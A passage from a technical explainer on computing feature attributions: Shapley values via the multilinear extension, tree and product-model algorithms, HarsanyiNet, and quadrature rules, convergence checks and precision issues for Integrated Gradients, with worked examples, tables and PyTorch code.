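$$\bar v(p_1, \dots, p_n) = \sum_{S} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} p_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - p_i).$$

This function is the multilinear extension of $v$. The Shapley value is the integral of its partial derivative along the diagonal, where all the probabilities are equal:

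$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \bar v}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt .$$

The right-hand side is the IG formula with $\bar v$ in place of the model and a path from "all off" to "all on".

Suppose each feature arrives at an independent and uniformly random time between 0 and 1, so that all orders of arrival are equally likely. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $t$. Since $\bar v$ is linear in $p_i$, its derivative with respect to $p_i$ is the expected output with feature $i$ on minus the expected output with it off. At $(t, \dots, t)$, this is the expected change in output when feature $i$ arrives at time $t$. Integrating over $t$ averages this change over all arrival times, which gives the Shapley value of feature $i$.

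Each probability appears in $\bar v$ with a power of at most one, so the derivative with respect to $p_i$ does not depend on $p_i$. Setting the other $n - 1$ probabilities to $t$ makes this derivative a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n - 1$, so $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ Gauss–Legendre points give the exact integral.

For 30 features, 15 points are enough. But each point requires an expected output, which for a general model is still an average over all the subsets. Estimating it from randomly chosen subsets introduces sampling error. Owen's formula therefore gives exact values efficiently only for models whose expected output can be computed without averaging over every subset.

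### When Shapley values and IG coincide

The simplest shortcut is available for functions that are linear in each feature separately, such as $x_1 x_2 + 3 x_2 x_3$. Let $X_i$ equal $x_i$ with probability $p_i$ and $x'_i$ otherwise. Its mean is $x'_i + p_i(x_i - x'_i)$. For independent variables, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, and no feature appears twice in the same product. The expected output is therefore the output at the means:

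$$\bar v(p) = F\big(x'_1 + p_1(x_1 - x'_1), \dots, x'_n + p_n(x_n - x'_n)\big).$$

On the diagonal, this is the model itself on the straight path from baseline to input. By the chain rule,

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial_i F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt = \mathrm{IG}_i(x).$$

The two methods also agree on additive models $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, where both give feature $i$ the change in its own term, $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$. Since both methods are linear, they agree on any sum of the two types. Every quadratic function is such a sum, because each of its terms is either a function of one feature or a product of two different ones, so one gradient at the midpoint gives the exact Shapley values of a quadratic model with any number of features. In the earlier example $x_1^2 + x_1 x_2 - 4x_1$, the attributions of 2 and 4 are also the Shapley values.

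IG and the Shapley value no longer agree when one feature in a product is squared. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ both output 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value depends only on these outputs, so it is (½, ½) for both functions. IG also depends on the outputs between the baseline and the input, and it gives (½, ½) for the first function but (2/3, 1/3) for the second.

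With other baselines, the two methods can even rank the features differently. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, derive both attributions for this kind of product. From the baseline (1, 0) to the input (3, 1), $x_1^2 x_2$ rises from 0 to 9. By their formulas, the Shapley values are 4 and 5, while IG gives 14/3 and 13/3. They also trained ReLU networks on simulated data and found only modest differences between the two methods. They conclude that the choice should depend on convenience, and prefer the Shapley value because it also works for tree models. However, their simulated functions had only five and eight features, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods compare on images.

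For an image with a black baseline, IG evaluates the model on dimmed copies of the whole photograph, while the Shapley value evaluates it on images that mix original pixels with black ones. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the mixtures less realistic.

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies yes/no tests to single features until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Ensembles add up the outputs of many trees. Shapley values add up in the same way, so one can compute them for each leaf of each tree separately.

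TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm, usually works without a baseline. When a question concerns an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. Suppose a leaf with the value 12 lies behind a question about age and then one about income. Half of the training examples went towards the leaf at the first question, and a third of those did at the second. With both features absent, the leaf contributes $12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 = 2$. If the input's age leads towards the leaf, switching age on replaces the weight ½ with 1 and doubles the contribution. Likewise, switching income on triples the contribution if the input's income leads towards the leaf. Switching on a feature that leads away from the leaf multiplies the contribution by 0.

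Let $r$ be the contribution with all features absent and $q_j$ the factor for feature $j$. Because the factors multiply, the expected contribution is again a product, and Owen's formula becomes

$$\phi_i = r\,(q_i - 1) \int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - t + t\,q_j)\, dt ,$$

where $j$ runs over the other features on the path to the leaf. Age receives $2 \cdot 1 \cdot \int_0^1 (1 + 2t)\, dt = 4$ and income receives $2 \cdot 2 \cdot \int_0^1 (1 + t)\, dt = 6$. Together they account for the rise from 2 to 12.

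*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) introduced Gauss–Legendre points for this integral. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reduced the number of points needed to $\lceil d/2 \rceil$, where $d$ is the largest number of different features on any path through the tree. Each path may use only a few features even when the dataset has hundreds.

Wettenstein and colleagues find that 8 points are enough in practice. In ten of their twelve test models, no path has more than 16 different features, so 8 points are exact by the theorem. The finding matters for the other two, where $d$ is 18 and 48. For $d = 48$ the theorem requires 24 points, but using more than 8 brought no visible improvement in single-precision arithmetic, which has about seven digits. The test measured only the completeness gap, not the errors of individual attributions.

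TreeSHAP's running time grows with the square of the tree's depth, while using 8 points per leaf takes the same amount of work at any depth. On an ensemble of 10,000 trees that classifies pictures of clothing, explaining 1,000 predictions on a processor took 5.6 seconds, compared with 51.8 for TreeSHAP. Across the twelve models, the speedup ranged from 1.06 to 10.59 times. The developers of XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles, have merged the processor version as a replacement for TreeSHAP.

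An exact formula can still give wrong numbers on a computer. Linear TreeSHAP, an algorithm from 2022, reconstructs a polynomial's coefficients from its values, which amplifies rounding errors. Li and colleagues measured its errors at up to $10^{15}$ times those of their quadrature method, which avoids the problem by using the polynomial's values directly. Wettenstein and colleagues found that TreeSHAP also becomes unstable in trees deeper than 32 levels.

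Weighting branches by training examples has another drawback, which better arithmetic cannot fix. Two trees that compute the same function can split on features in different orders and so receive different attributions, which violates implementation invariance. Using an actual baseline avoids this, because the attributions then depend only on the model's outputs.

### Products of single-feature functions

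Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, extend the calculation to any model that is a sum of products of single-feature functions. Let $u_j$ be the factor of feature $j$ at the input and $u'_j$ its factor at the baseline. For each product,

$$\phi_i = (u_i - u'_i) \int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} \big((1 - t)\,u'_j + t\,u_j\big)\, dt .$$

This covers tree ensembles, kernel machines with Gaussian kernels, and Cox models, which medical researchers use to predict relative risk. It also covers the odds in logistic regression but not the probability, whose exact Shapley values are intractable in general.

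Suppose smoking doubles a patient's risk relative to the baseline and age triples it, so the relative risk rises from 1 to 6. With two features, the single point $t = \tfrac12$ gives the exact Shapley values, which are $1 \cdot 2 = 2$ for smoking and $2 \cdot 1.5 = 3$ for age. A Cox model is the exponential of a weighted sum, so the earlier formula for a single unit gives its IG attributions without integration. They are proportional to $\ln 2$ and $\ln 3$, which makes them 1.93 for smoking and 3.07 for age. For this model, the Shapley values are nearly the same as the IG attributions but take more computation.

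Exact values need more points as the number of features grows, which can make them slow to compute. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a Cox model on data from patients with brain tumours, using 396,065 DNA methylation measurements as features. Exact values required 198,033 points. Computing them for one patient, averaged over 30 other patients as baselines, took 311 seconds on a graphics card.

They therefore derive an error bound computable from the factors before choosing the number of points. The bound shrinks geometrically as points are added, fastest when most features change the product only slightly. For a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the bound guaranteed that accuracy with 41 to 53 points, which took 0.36 seconds. The largest difference from the full calculation was $1.75 \times 10^{-7}$.

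The bound does not cover rounding error. A product of hundreds of thousands of factors can also exceed the range of floating-point numbers, so the software adds logarithms instead of multiplying. It computes the full product once per point and divides out one factor for each feature, so the work is proportional to the number of features times the number of points.

### A network with Shapley values built in

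Ordinary neural networks have no such product structure. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, design a network whose forward pass provides everything needed for exact Shapley values. The design uses a result by the economist John Harsanyi, which splits the change in output into one interaction $I(S)$ for each set of features $S$. The interaction is what the set adds beyond the interactions of all its smaller subsets. A feature's Shapley value is its equal share of every interaction it belongs to:

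$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|} .$$

In HarsanyiNet, each unit represents the interaction of one set of features. The unit computes a weighted sum of selected units in the previous layer, but outputs zero if any of them is zero. A ReLU follows. Let $R_u$ be the set of all input features that unit $u$ depends on. Setting any of them to the baseline switches the unit off, and features outside the set have no effect on it. Skip connections carry every unit's output $z_u$ to the final layer, which adds them up with weights $w_u$. The Shapley values are therefore

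$$\phi_i = \sum_{u:\, i \in R_u} \frac{w_u\, z_u(x)}{|R_u|} .$$

For example, if a unit that depends on the eyes, nose and mouth adds 6 to the score for "face", each of the three receives 2. If another unit depends only on the eyes and adds 1, the eyes receive 3 in total. During training, the network learns which units to connect, using a smooth approximation of the on/off rule.

Chen and colleagues compare HarsanyiNet with ShapNets, an earlier design. Shallow ShapNets compute exact Shapley values but only allow interactions between a few features. Deep ShapNets allow more, but their values are no longer exact. The table gives the models' accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and income prediction from census data, along with the error of their Shapley values.

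| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Census | Error of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarsanyiNet | 99.16% | 89.34% | 84.57% | at most $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Shallow ShapNet | 40.18% | 20.48% | 84.14% | at most $5.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Deep ShapNet | 93.85% | 73.51% | 84.72% | 0.41 to 0.89 |

The errors in HarsanyiNet's Shapley values are at the level of rounding. For images, Chen and colleagues checked the values by varying only 12 randomly chosen locations, because evaluating every subset of locations in the whole image would be impossible. On the same networks, sampling methods needed thousands of forward passes to produce reasonably accurate values.

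The design fixes the baseline at zero, and for images its features are locations in the output of a first convolutional layer, not pixels. The number of units also limits how many interactions the network can represent. In the CIFAR-10 network, all units at one location in a layer share the same set of features, so 10 layers of 16 by 16 locations can represent at most 2,560 interactions, out of $2^{256}$ subsets of locations. Chen and colleagues argue that this is enough because ordinary networks also rely on few interactions, and they show this for several small networks. But their accuracy comparison is with ShapNets, so it does not measure how much accuracy the design loses relative to an ordinary network.

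Removing biases also restricts the architecture, fixes the baseline and requires training a new network, but it changes much less. The remaining layers are standard, the features can be pixels, and Hesse and colleagues' networks lost at most 1.4 percentage points of top-five accuracy on ImageNet, a far harder task than CIFAR-10. HarsanyiNet doesn't need a backward pass, but this is a small advantage if the network is less accurate or takes longer to train.

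One pass through a network without biases gives exact IG attributions, but not exact Shapley values. The earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ outputs 6 at (2, 1), and IG attributes all of it to $x_1$. The output is also 6 at (2, 0), but it is 1 at (0, 1), so $x_2$ contributes 1 if it is added before $x_1$ and 0 if it is added after. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, ½, which leaves 5½ for $x_1$.

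## Approximating the integral on an ordinary network

Most trained networks have biases, smooth activations or attention, and retraining them is often not an option. For such a network, one approximates the IG integral numerically. The procedure is:

1. Choose the output to explain and the baseline, and run the model on both the baseline and the input.
2. Choose a quadrature rule.
3. Choose a number of points $m$ to start with.
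4. Compute the gradients in batches that fit into memory.
5. Compare the sum of the attributions with $F(x) - F(x')$, and compare each attribution with its value at $2m$ points.
6. If either comparison fails, double the number of points and repeat.

### The output and the baseline

Whether the output being explained is a probability or a logit affects how hard the integral is to approximate. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, followed the probability that the image classifier InceptionV3 assigns to a class as a black image brightens into a photograph. In their example, the probability was already 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path and ended at 0.89. Nearly all of the change happens in the first quarter, so three quarters of evenly spaced points contribute almost nothing to the integral. A logit has no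 upper limit and usually changes more gradually. Attribution software computes attributions for whatever the model returns, so if the last layer is a softmax, one has to remove it to get attributions for the logit.

It also helps to run the model on the exact baseline that the calculation will use. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this matters. Its model answers multiple-choice questions and can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them. The paper attributes the "width" of an answer, which is the total probability assigned to groups containing that answer and at least one other. One example compares a prompt containing a decisive test result with the same prompt without it. When the model processed both prompts normally, adding the result reduced the width by 0.479. IG needs a baseline of the same length as the input, so the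 shorter prompt was fitted to the positions of the longer one. Measured from this modified baseline, the width rose by 0.003. The IG attributions added up to this rise with an error of only 0.00001, so they were numerically accurate but explained the wrong change. One extra forward pass on the modified baseline is enough to detect the problem.

### Five quadrature rules

Let $g(\alpha)$ be the partial derivative with respect to one feature at position $\alpha$ on the path. Every common rule estimates the average of $g$ with a weighted sum $\sum_k w_k\, g(\alpha_k)$, where the weights are positive and add up to 1.

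The left and right rules divide the path into $m$ equal intervals and evaluate $g$ at the start or the end of each, respectively. If the slope of $g$ never exceeds $M_1$ in absolute value, the error of either rule is at most $M_1/(2m)$, because that is the most $g$ can differ, on average over an interval, from its value at whichever endpoint the rule uses. Most descriptions of IG give the right rule, with points at $k/m$.

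The midpoint rule evaluates $g$ in the middle of each interval. If $g$ is linear on an interval, the errors in the two halves cancel, so only curvature causes an error. If $M_2$ bounds the absolute value of the second derivative of $g$, the error is at most $M_2/(24m^2)$. The trapezoidal rule averages the left and right rules. It needs $m + 1$ points for $m$ intervals, and its error is at most $M_2/(12m^2)$.

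Gauss–Legendre quadrature with $m$ points is exact for polynomials of degree up to $2m - 1$. Suppose some such polynomial stays within $\delta$ of $g$ along the whole path. Replacing $g$ by the polynomial changes both the estimate and the true average by at most $\delta$, and the two are equal for the polynomial, so the total error is at most $2\delta$. For a real-analytic $g$, the best possible $\delta$ shrinks geometrically as the degree increases, so a few more points can add several correct digits.

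The table compares the rules on two earlier examples, both with a zero baseline and an exact attribution of 1/3 for $x_2$. The smooth example is $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1), and the other is the network with two hidden units and $b = -1$ at (2, 1). The trapezoidal rule uses 5 and 11 points here so that it has the same intervals as the other rules.

| Rule | Error if $g$ is smooth | Smooth, $m = 4$ | Smooth, $m = 10$ | ReLU, $m = 4$ | ReLU, $m = 10$ |
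|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | $1/m$ | 0.219 | 0.285 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Right | $1/m$ | 0.469 | 0.385 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| Midpoint | $1/m^2$ | 0.328 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| Trapezoidal | $1/m^2$ | 0.344 | 0.335 | 0.375 | 0.350 |
| Gauss–Legendre | geometric | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.352 |

The midpoint rule with 4 points is more accurate than the left or right rule with 10 in the smooth example, but not in the ReLU example.

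### Why ReLUs slow the rules down

Where a ReLU switches, the output has a kink and the gradient jumps, so the bounds $M_1$ and $M_2$ no longer exist. The error then depends on how much weight the rule puts on the wrong side of the jump.

In the ReLU example, the gradient is (1, 1) on the first third of the path and (3, 0) on the rest. The midpoint rule with 4 points has one point in the first third, so it gives this stretch a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/3. This gives an attribution of (5, 0.25), while the exact value is (14/3, 1/3). With 10 points, three lie in the first third, and the attribution is (4.8, 0.3). At a single jump, the midpoint and trapezoidal rules can assign up to $1/(2m)$ of the weight to the wrong side, and the left and right rules up to $1/m$. The error therefore shrinks only in proportion to $1/m$, though not steadily. With 3 points, for example, the midpoint rule has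 one point in the first third, and the attribution happens to be exact.

With 4 points, Gauss–Legendre quadrature does worse than the midpoint rule. One of its points is at 0.330, just before the jump at 0.333, and has almost a third of the total weight. Gauss–Legendre points are closer together near the ends of the path, so in the middle they are about 1.6 times as far apart as evenly spaced ones.

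In a large ReLU network, the gradient makes thousands of small jumps along the path. The errors from these jumps partly cancel, and when sampled at a few dozen points, the gradient can look like a smooth curve with some noise. This may be why the trapezoidal rule usually needed fewer points than the left rule in Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements on ReLU networks. There is little published data on convergence rates. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data with 100 features, the completeness gap of its method roughly halved each time the number of points doubled. That is the $1/m$ rate, but the method also estimates some derivatives by finite differences, and the experiment doesn't separate the error from those estimates from the error of the numerical integration.

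Gauss–Legendre quadrature is a good default for networks with smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, and the midpoint or trapezoidal rule is a good default for ReLU networks. Doubling the number of intervals in the trapezoidal rule also keeps all the old points, so only the new ones need gradients. Almost all Gauss–Legendre points move when $m$ changes, so doubling $m$ means computing the gradients again from scratch.

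Software libraries differ in the rule they use. Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, offers all five. Its defaults are Gauss–Legendre quadrature, 50 points and a zero baseline, and it returns the completeness gap only on request. Seldon's *integrated gradients* documentation for the library Alibi lists the same rule and number of points. According to its *integrated gradients* page, Xplique uses the trapezoidal rule because it is more accurate than the left rule.

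### How many points people use

The numbers in recent work range from 8 to over 2,000.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting graph networks that model the Earth system, recommends 8 points for interactive use. In a case study of Hurricane Laura, 4 points accounted for 99.42% of the change in predicted temperature, but the gap at 4 points varied a lot across 50 randomly chosen targets. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses 64 points to divide an image network's output among 16,384 pathways.

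Language models have needed more integration points. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used IG to find the five most important words in a question, then asked the model to revise its explanation of its answer to take these words into account. They tried nine point counts between 100 and 1,500 on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the completeness gap barely changed beyond 500 points. Qwen converged more slowly and less regularly, so they used 1,000 points for it. They suspect that a difference in architecture explains this but did not investigate.

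Achara and colleagues averaged IG over 128 baselines for a single question. They used 512 points for 123 of the baselines and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

| Source | Model | Points per path |
|---|---|---|
| *GNN-VIEW* | Earth-system graph networks | 8 |
| Captum | any (default) | 50 |
| *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* | image network | 64 |
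| Wang and Atanasova | Falcon, Llama, Mistral | 500 |
| Wang and Atanasova | Qwen | 1,000 |
| Achara and colleagues | classifier built on SmolLM3 | 512 to 2,048 |

These numbers come from different models, baselines and tolerances, so none of them is a safe choice for another network. Captum's default of 50 steps is a tenth of what Wang and Atanasova chose for Llama, and a user who doesn't request the gap will not notice if 50 is too low.

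A zero baseline can make the integral especially hard to approximate for language models, because they normalise their vectors. For the earlier function $x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \varepsilon}$ at (3, 4) with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the output reaches half its final value at $\alpha \approx 0.0004$. The first of 1,000 midpoints is at 0.0005, so none falls in the stretch where the first half of the change happens. Achara and colleagues reported results that fit this pattern, though they did not test whether normalisation was the cause. They used Expected Gradients, which averages IG over several baselines by sampling random baselines and random points on the paths. For a quantity that ranges from 0 to 1, the median gap was 0.64 with zero embeddings as the baseline and 0.07 with other prompts as baselines. Wang and Atanasova avoided zero by using the embedding of the end-of-text token as the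 baseline.

### Memory and low precision

The gradients at different points don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can compute many of them in parallel. By default, Captum puts every point for every input into a single batch. Eight photographs with 50 points each therefore become 400 images, and the backward pass needs the intermediate values of all of them. Setting `internal_batch_size` to 40 splits the work into ten batches and gives the same attributions up to rounding. The network has to be in inference mode, because otherwise batch normalisation would make the result for each point depend on the other points in its batch.

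Large models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, commonly in one of two formats. FP16 keeps about three significant digits but cannot represent numbers above 65,504. BF16 has roughly the range of ordinary 32-bit numbers (FP32) but keeps only two to three digits. In one of Achara and colleagues' calculations on Llama-2-7B, FP16 produced infinite or undefined attributions, while BF16 gave finite ones.

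Finite values can still be inaccurate, and adding more points stops helping beyond a certain limit. BF16 has only 128 values between 0.5 and 1. If a feature goes from 0 to 1 in 1,000 steps, about 500 of them fall in this range, so roughly four neighbouring points share each value. The completeness check also becomes coarse, because BF16 values near 20 are 0.125 apart and cannot represent smaller differences between logits of that size.

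Some precautions take almost no extra time. The running total of the gradients should be in 32 bits even if the model is not. Captum does this by storing the quadrature weights as 32-bit numbers, which also limits a 64-bit calculation to about seven digits. If FP16 gradients round to zero, one can multiply the output by a constant before the backward pass and divide the attributions by it afterwards. When the exact values of the attributions matter, running the whole model in FP32 is safer, as Achara and colleagues did for their final calculations. With FP32 and more points, the gap in four test cases fell to at most 0.00001.

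### What the completeness gap can miss

Let $e_i$ be the error in the attribution of feature $i$. The completeness gap is $|\sum_i e_i|$, so a gap clearly larger than rounding error means that some attributions are wrong. With $n$ features, the average absolute error is at least the gap divided by $n$.

A small gap proves much less, because errors can cancel, as they did earlier for the function $H$. This also happens with smooth functions, such as

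$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2 - x_1 x_2^2$$

at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The two terms are equal everywhere on the path, so the output stays at zero. The gradient at $(\alpha, \alpha)$ is $(\alpha^2, -\alpha^2)$, and the exact attribution is (1/3, −1/3). Whatever the rule and the number of points, the two estimates add up to zero, so the gap is always zero. Yet a single midpoint gives (1/4, −1/4), which is 25% too small for both features.

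The gap is therefore a weaker check than *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* suggests. Feng and colleagues use their theorem about the gap to justify treating it as a proxy for numerical integration error. But the theorem only covers the error summed over all features, and individual attributions can have larger errors.

Measurements on real networks show the same weakness. With the smallest number of points, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* reports an overall gap below 1% of the change in output. The paper therefore also compares individual contributions with their values at 512 points. On the vast majority of images, the sets of pathways with the largest contributions at 64 and 512 points overlapped by more than 90%.

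Stable rankings also don't guarantee accurate attributions. In four test cases, Achara and colleagues repeated the Expected Gradients calculation with different numbers of samples, using other prompts as baselines. The word rankings hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.995, but the attributions differed by 16% and missed the required sum by 0.065.

The gap is also only meaningful for signed attributions along a single path. Wang and Atanasova take the absolute value of each token's attribution before summing over the tokens in a word, and Achara and colleagues rank tokens by the length of a vector of attributions. Neither score necessarily adds up to the change in output, so the gap must be checked before taking absolute values or lengths. When averaging over several baselines, Achara and colleagues check each one separately, because a positive gap for one baseline can cancel a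 negative gap for another.

### Comparing with twice as many points

Comparing each attribution at $m$ and $2m$ points catches errors that cancel in the sum and gives an estimate of the error remaining at $2m$ points. If the error is proportional to $1/m$, doubling $m$ halves it, so the change in the attribution equals the remaining error. If the error is proportional to $1/m^2$, the change is three times the remaining error. In the example with zero gap, going from one midpoint to two changes the attribution of $x_1$ by 1/16, from 1/4 to 5/16, which is three times the remaining error of 1/48.

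With ReLUs, this comparison can miss an error by coincidence. In the network with two hidden units, the right-endpoint rule gives exactly (4.8, 0.3) with both 10 and 20 points, although the exact attribution is (4.67, 0.33). The completeness gap of 0.1 reveals the error, so it makes sense to require both a small gap and stable attributions.

GNN-VIEW also combines the two checks, but it compares the attributions at $m$ and $2m$ points by their correlation. Correlation doesn't change if all attributions are too large by the same factor, so comparing the actual values is stricter. Achara and colleagues require the attributions at two resolutions to differ by at most 10% overall and their rankings to have a correlation of at least 0.95. They describe these thresholds as practical choices for their study, not guarantees.

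This PyTorch code implements the procedure with the midpoint rule. `F` takes a batch and returns one logit per row. The input `x` and its baseline `x0` have no batch dimension.

```python
import torch

def ig(F, x, x0, m, chunk=32):
    total = torch.zeros_like(x, dtype=torch.float32)
    for a in ((torch.arange(m) + 0.5) / m).split(chunk):
        a = a.to(x).view(-1, *[1] * x.dim())
        z = (x0 + a * (x - x0)).detach().requires_grad_()
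        grad, = torch.autograd.grad(F(z).sum(), z)
        total += grad.float().sum(0)
    return (x - x0).float() * total / m

def ig_checked(F, x, x0, tol=0.01, m=32, max_m=4096):
    with torch.no_grad():
        change = (F(x[None]) - F(x0[None])).item()
    old = ig(F, x, x0, m)
    while m < max_m:
        m *= 2
        new = ig(F, x, x0, m)
        size = new.abs().sum().item()
        gap = abs(new.sum().item() - change)
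        moved = (new - old).abs().sum().item()
        if max(gap, moved) <= tol * size:
            return new, m
        old = new
    raise RuntimeError("no convergence: more points or higher precision needed")
```

The code divides the gap by the sum of the absolute attributions. Dividing by $F(x) - F(x')$ is more common, but it gives a huge relative gap whenever the output is nearly the same at both ends of the path.

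The right tolerance depends on the use. Someone who reports that a feature added 2.3 to a score needs accurate values, while someone who only wants the most important words can stop once the ranking is stable. Wang and Atanasova's results suggest that even a well-converged ranking may not justify the computation. When they used IG to select the important words, 36.3% of the revised explanations left out a word known to have changed the answer. The share was 36.0% when they used the model's attention weights and 37.2% when they asked the model to select the words.

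### Placing the points where the output changes

If most of the change happens on a short stretch of the path, most of the points should be there. Bhat and Raychowdhury do this in two stages:

1. Divide the path into a few equal intervals, and compute the class probability at their boundaries. This takes only forward passes.
2. Distribute the $m$ points among the intervals in proportion to the square root of the change in probability, and apply a uniform rule within each interval. The sum of the results is the attribution.

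Suppose four intervals account for 81%, 9%, 9% and 1% of the change, and there are 64 points to distribute. The square roots are in the ratio 9:3:3:1, so the intervals receive 36, 12, 12 and 4 points. Bhat and Raychowdhury first tried distributing the points in direct proportion to the change, but this left almost none for the flat parts. In the example, the last interval would receive less than one point. Using more than eight intervals caused the same problem even with square roots.

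On InceptionV3 with ImageNet photographs, the method was 2.6 times faster than uniform spacing at reaching a completeness gap of 0.02, and 3.6 times faster at reaching 0.005. The extra forward passes took at most 3.2% of the total time.

Bhat and Raychowdhury compared their method with a plain sum over evenly spaced points, so its advantage over the midpoint rule or Captum's Gauss–Legendre default is unknown. They also matched the two methods by their completeness gap, not by the errors of individual attributions. The change in output is an imperfect guide to where the gradients are large, for the same reason that the gap is an imperfect measure of error. In the example $x_1^2 x_2 - x_1 x_2^2$, the output doesn't change in any interval, so the method has no basis for placing the points. A minimum number of points per interval would be a simple safeguard.

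Achara and colleagues reduced the number of points by varying it across baselines instead of along the path. They started with fewer points and refined only the integrals that needed it, which brought the average gap down to 0.004. Using 2,048 points for all 128 baselines would have taken 262,144 gradient evaluations, 3.6 times as many as their final calculation. This comparison leaves out the computation they used on earlier attempts, and they did not run the larger calculation to compare its accuracy.

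### Methods that compute a different average

Better integration rules and point placement still estimate the same integral, so the attributions converge to the same values as $m$ grows. Other methods with similar names change the path or weight the gradients differently, so they don't converge to IG however many points they use. *Guided Integrated Gradients*, for example, moves the features with small gradients first. Bhat and Raychowdhury point out that this makes each step depend on the gradient at the previous step, so a graphics card cannot process the points of a path in parallel.

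Path-sampled IG changes the weights. To make attributions depend less on a single baseline, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, pick a random position $s$ on the path, compute IG with the point there as the baseline, and average over $s$. Computed literally, this requires a complete path integral for every sampled baseline.

They show that a single integral is enough. IG from position $s$ collects the gradients between $s$ and 1:

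$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; s) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_s^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The gradient at position $\alpha$ is therefore part of the result whenever $s \leq \alpha$. Let $G(\alpha)$ be the probability of this. Averaging over $s$ gives

$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

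If all positions are equally likely, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$. Approximating the integral takes as many gradient evaluations as ordinary IG with the same number of points. For smooth models, the error of the right-endpoint rule shrinks as $1/m$, whereas the error from $m$ randomly sampled baselines shrinks only as $1/\sqrt m$.

This reduces the computation needed for path-sampled IG, but it doesn't compute IG itself. Path-sampled attributions add up to the output at the input minus the *average* output along the path, so they don't satisfy ordinary completeness. For a linear model, uniform sampling halves every attribution. In the network with two hidden units, it gives (2.78, 0.06) instead of (4.67, 0.33), so the attribution to $x_1$ is 50 times that to $x_2$ instead of 14 times.

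Kamalov and colleagues also argue that the method is more stable. If the gradients along the path have independent random noise, uniform sampling reduces the variance of the attributions to a third of IG's, which they confirmed on three functions of three variables. But the attributions also become smaller. For a linear model they are half the size of IG's, and halving IG's attributions would reduce the variance to a quarter. Relative to their size, path-sampled attributions for such a model are therefore about 15% noisier than IG's.

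## One-pass substitutes when the exact formula does not hold

When a network is not homogeneous and 50 gradient evaluations per attribution are too many, one can use methods that need only a single backward pass. They don't compute the average gradient, so their attributions generally differ from IG's even with exact arithmetic. Each method satisfies only some of the axioms.

### Input×Gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation

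Input×Gradient is the simplest substitute. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) looks quite different. It starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit divides the score it receives, its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they added to the unit's sum. If unit $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$ and has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; R_j ,$$

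where a small $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Activation functions pass relevance on unchanged.

In the earlier example with two hidden units and $b = -1$, the first unit's sum at (2, 1) is $4 - 1 - 1 = 2$. Its relevance is also 2, so $x_1$ receives 4, and $x_2$ and the bias receive −1 each. The second unit passes 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. In total the features receive (6, 0), the same as with Input×Gradient.

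Ancona and colleagues prove that basic LRP is Input×Gradient with the slope of each activation function replaced by the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the two methods are equivalent on every ReLU network. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already shown this equivalence. According to Hesse and colleagues, Input×Gradient satisfies sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and symmetry, but not sensitivity (a) or completeness. The same is therefore true of basic LRP on a ReLU network, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$.

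The two methods differ for other activations. For tanh, GELU and SiLU, which are zero at zero, $\sigma(z)/z$ is the average slope between 0 and $z$. But the sigmoid outputs ½ at zero, so the ratio grows without bound as $z$ approaches zero. At $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the sigmoid's slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrates the attribution on a few features and gives no meaningful result.

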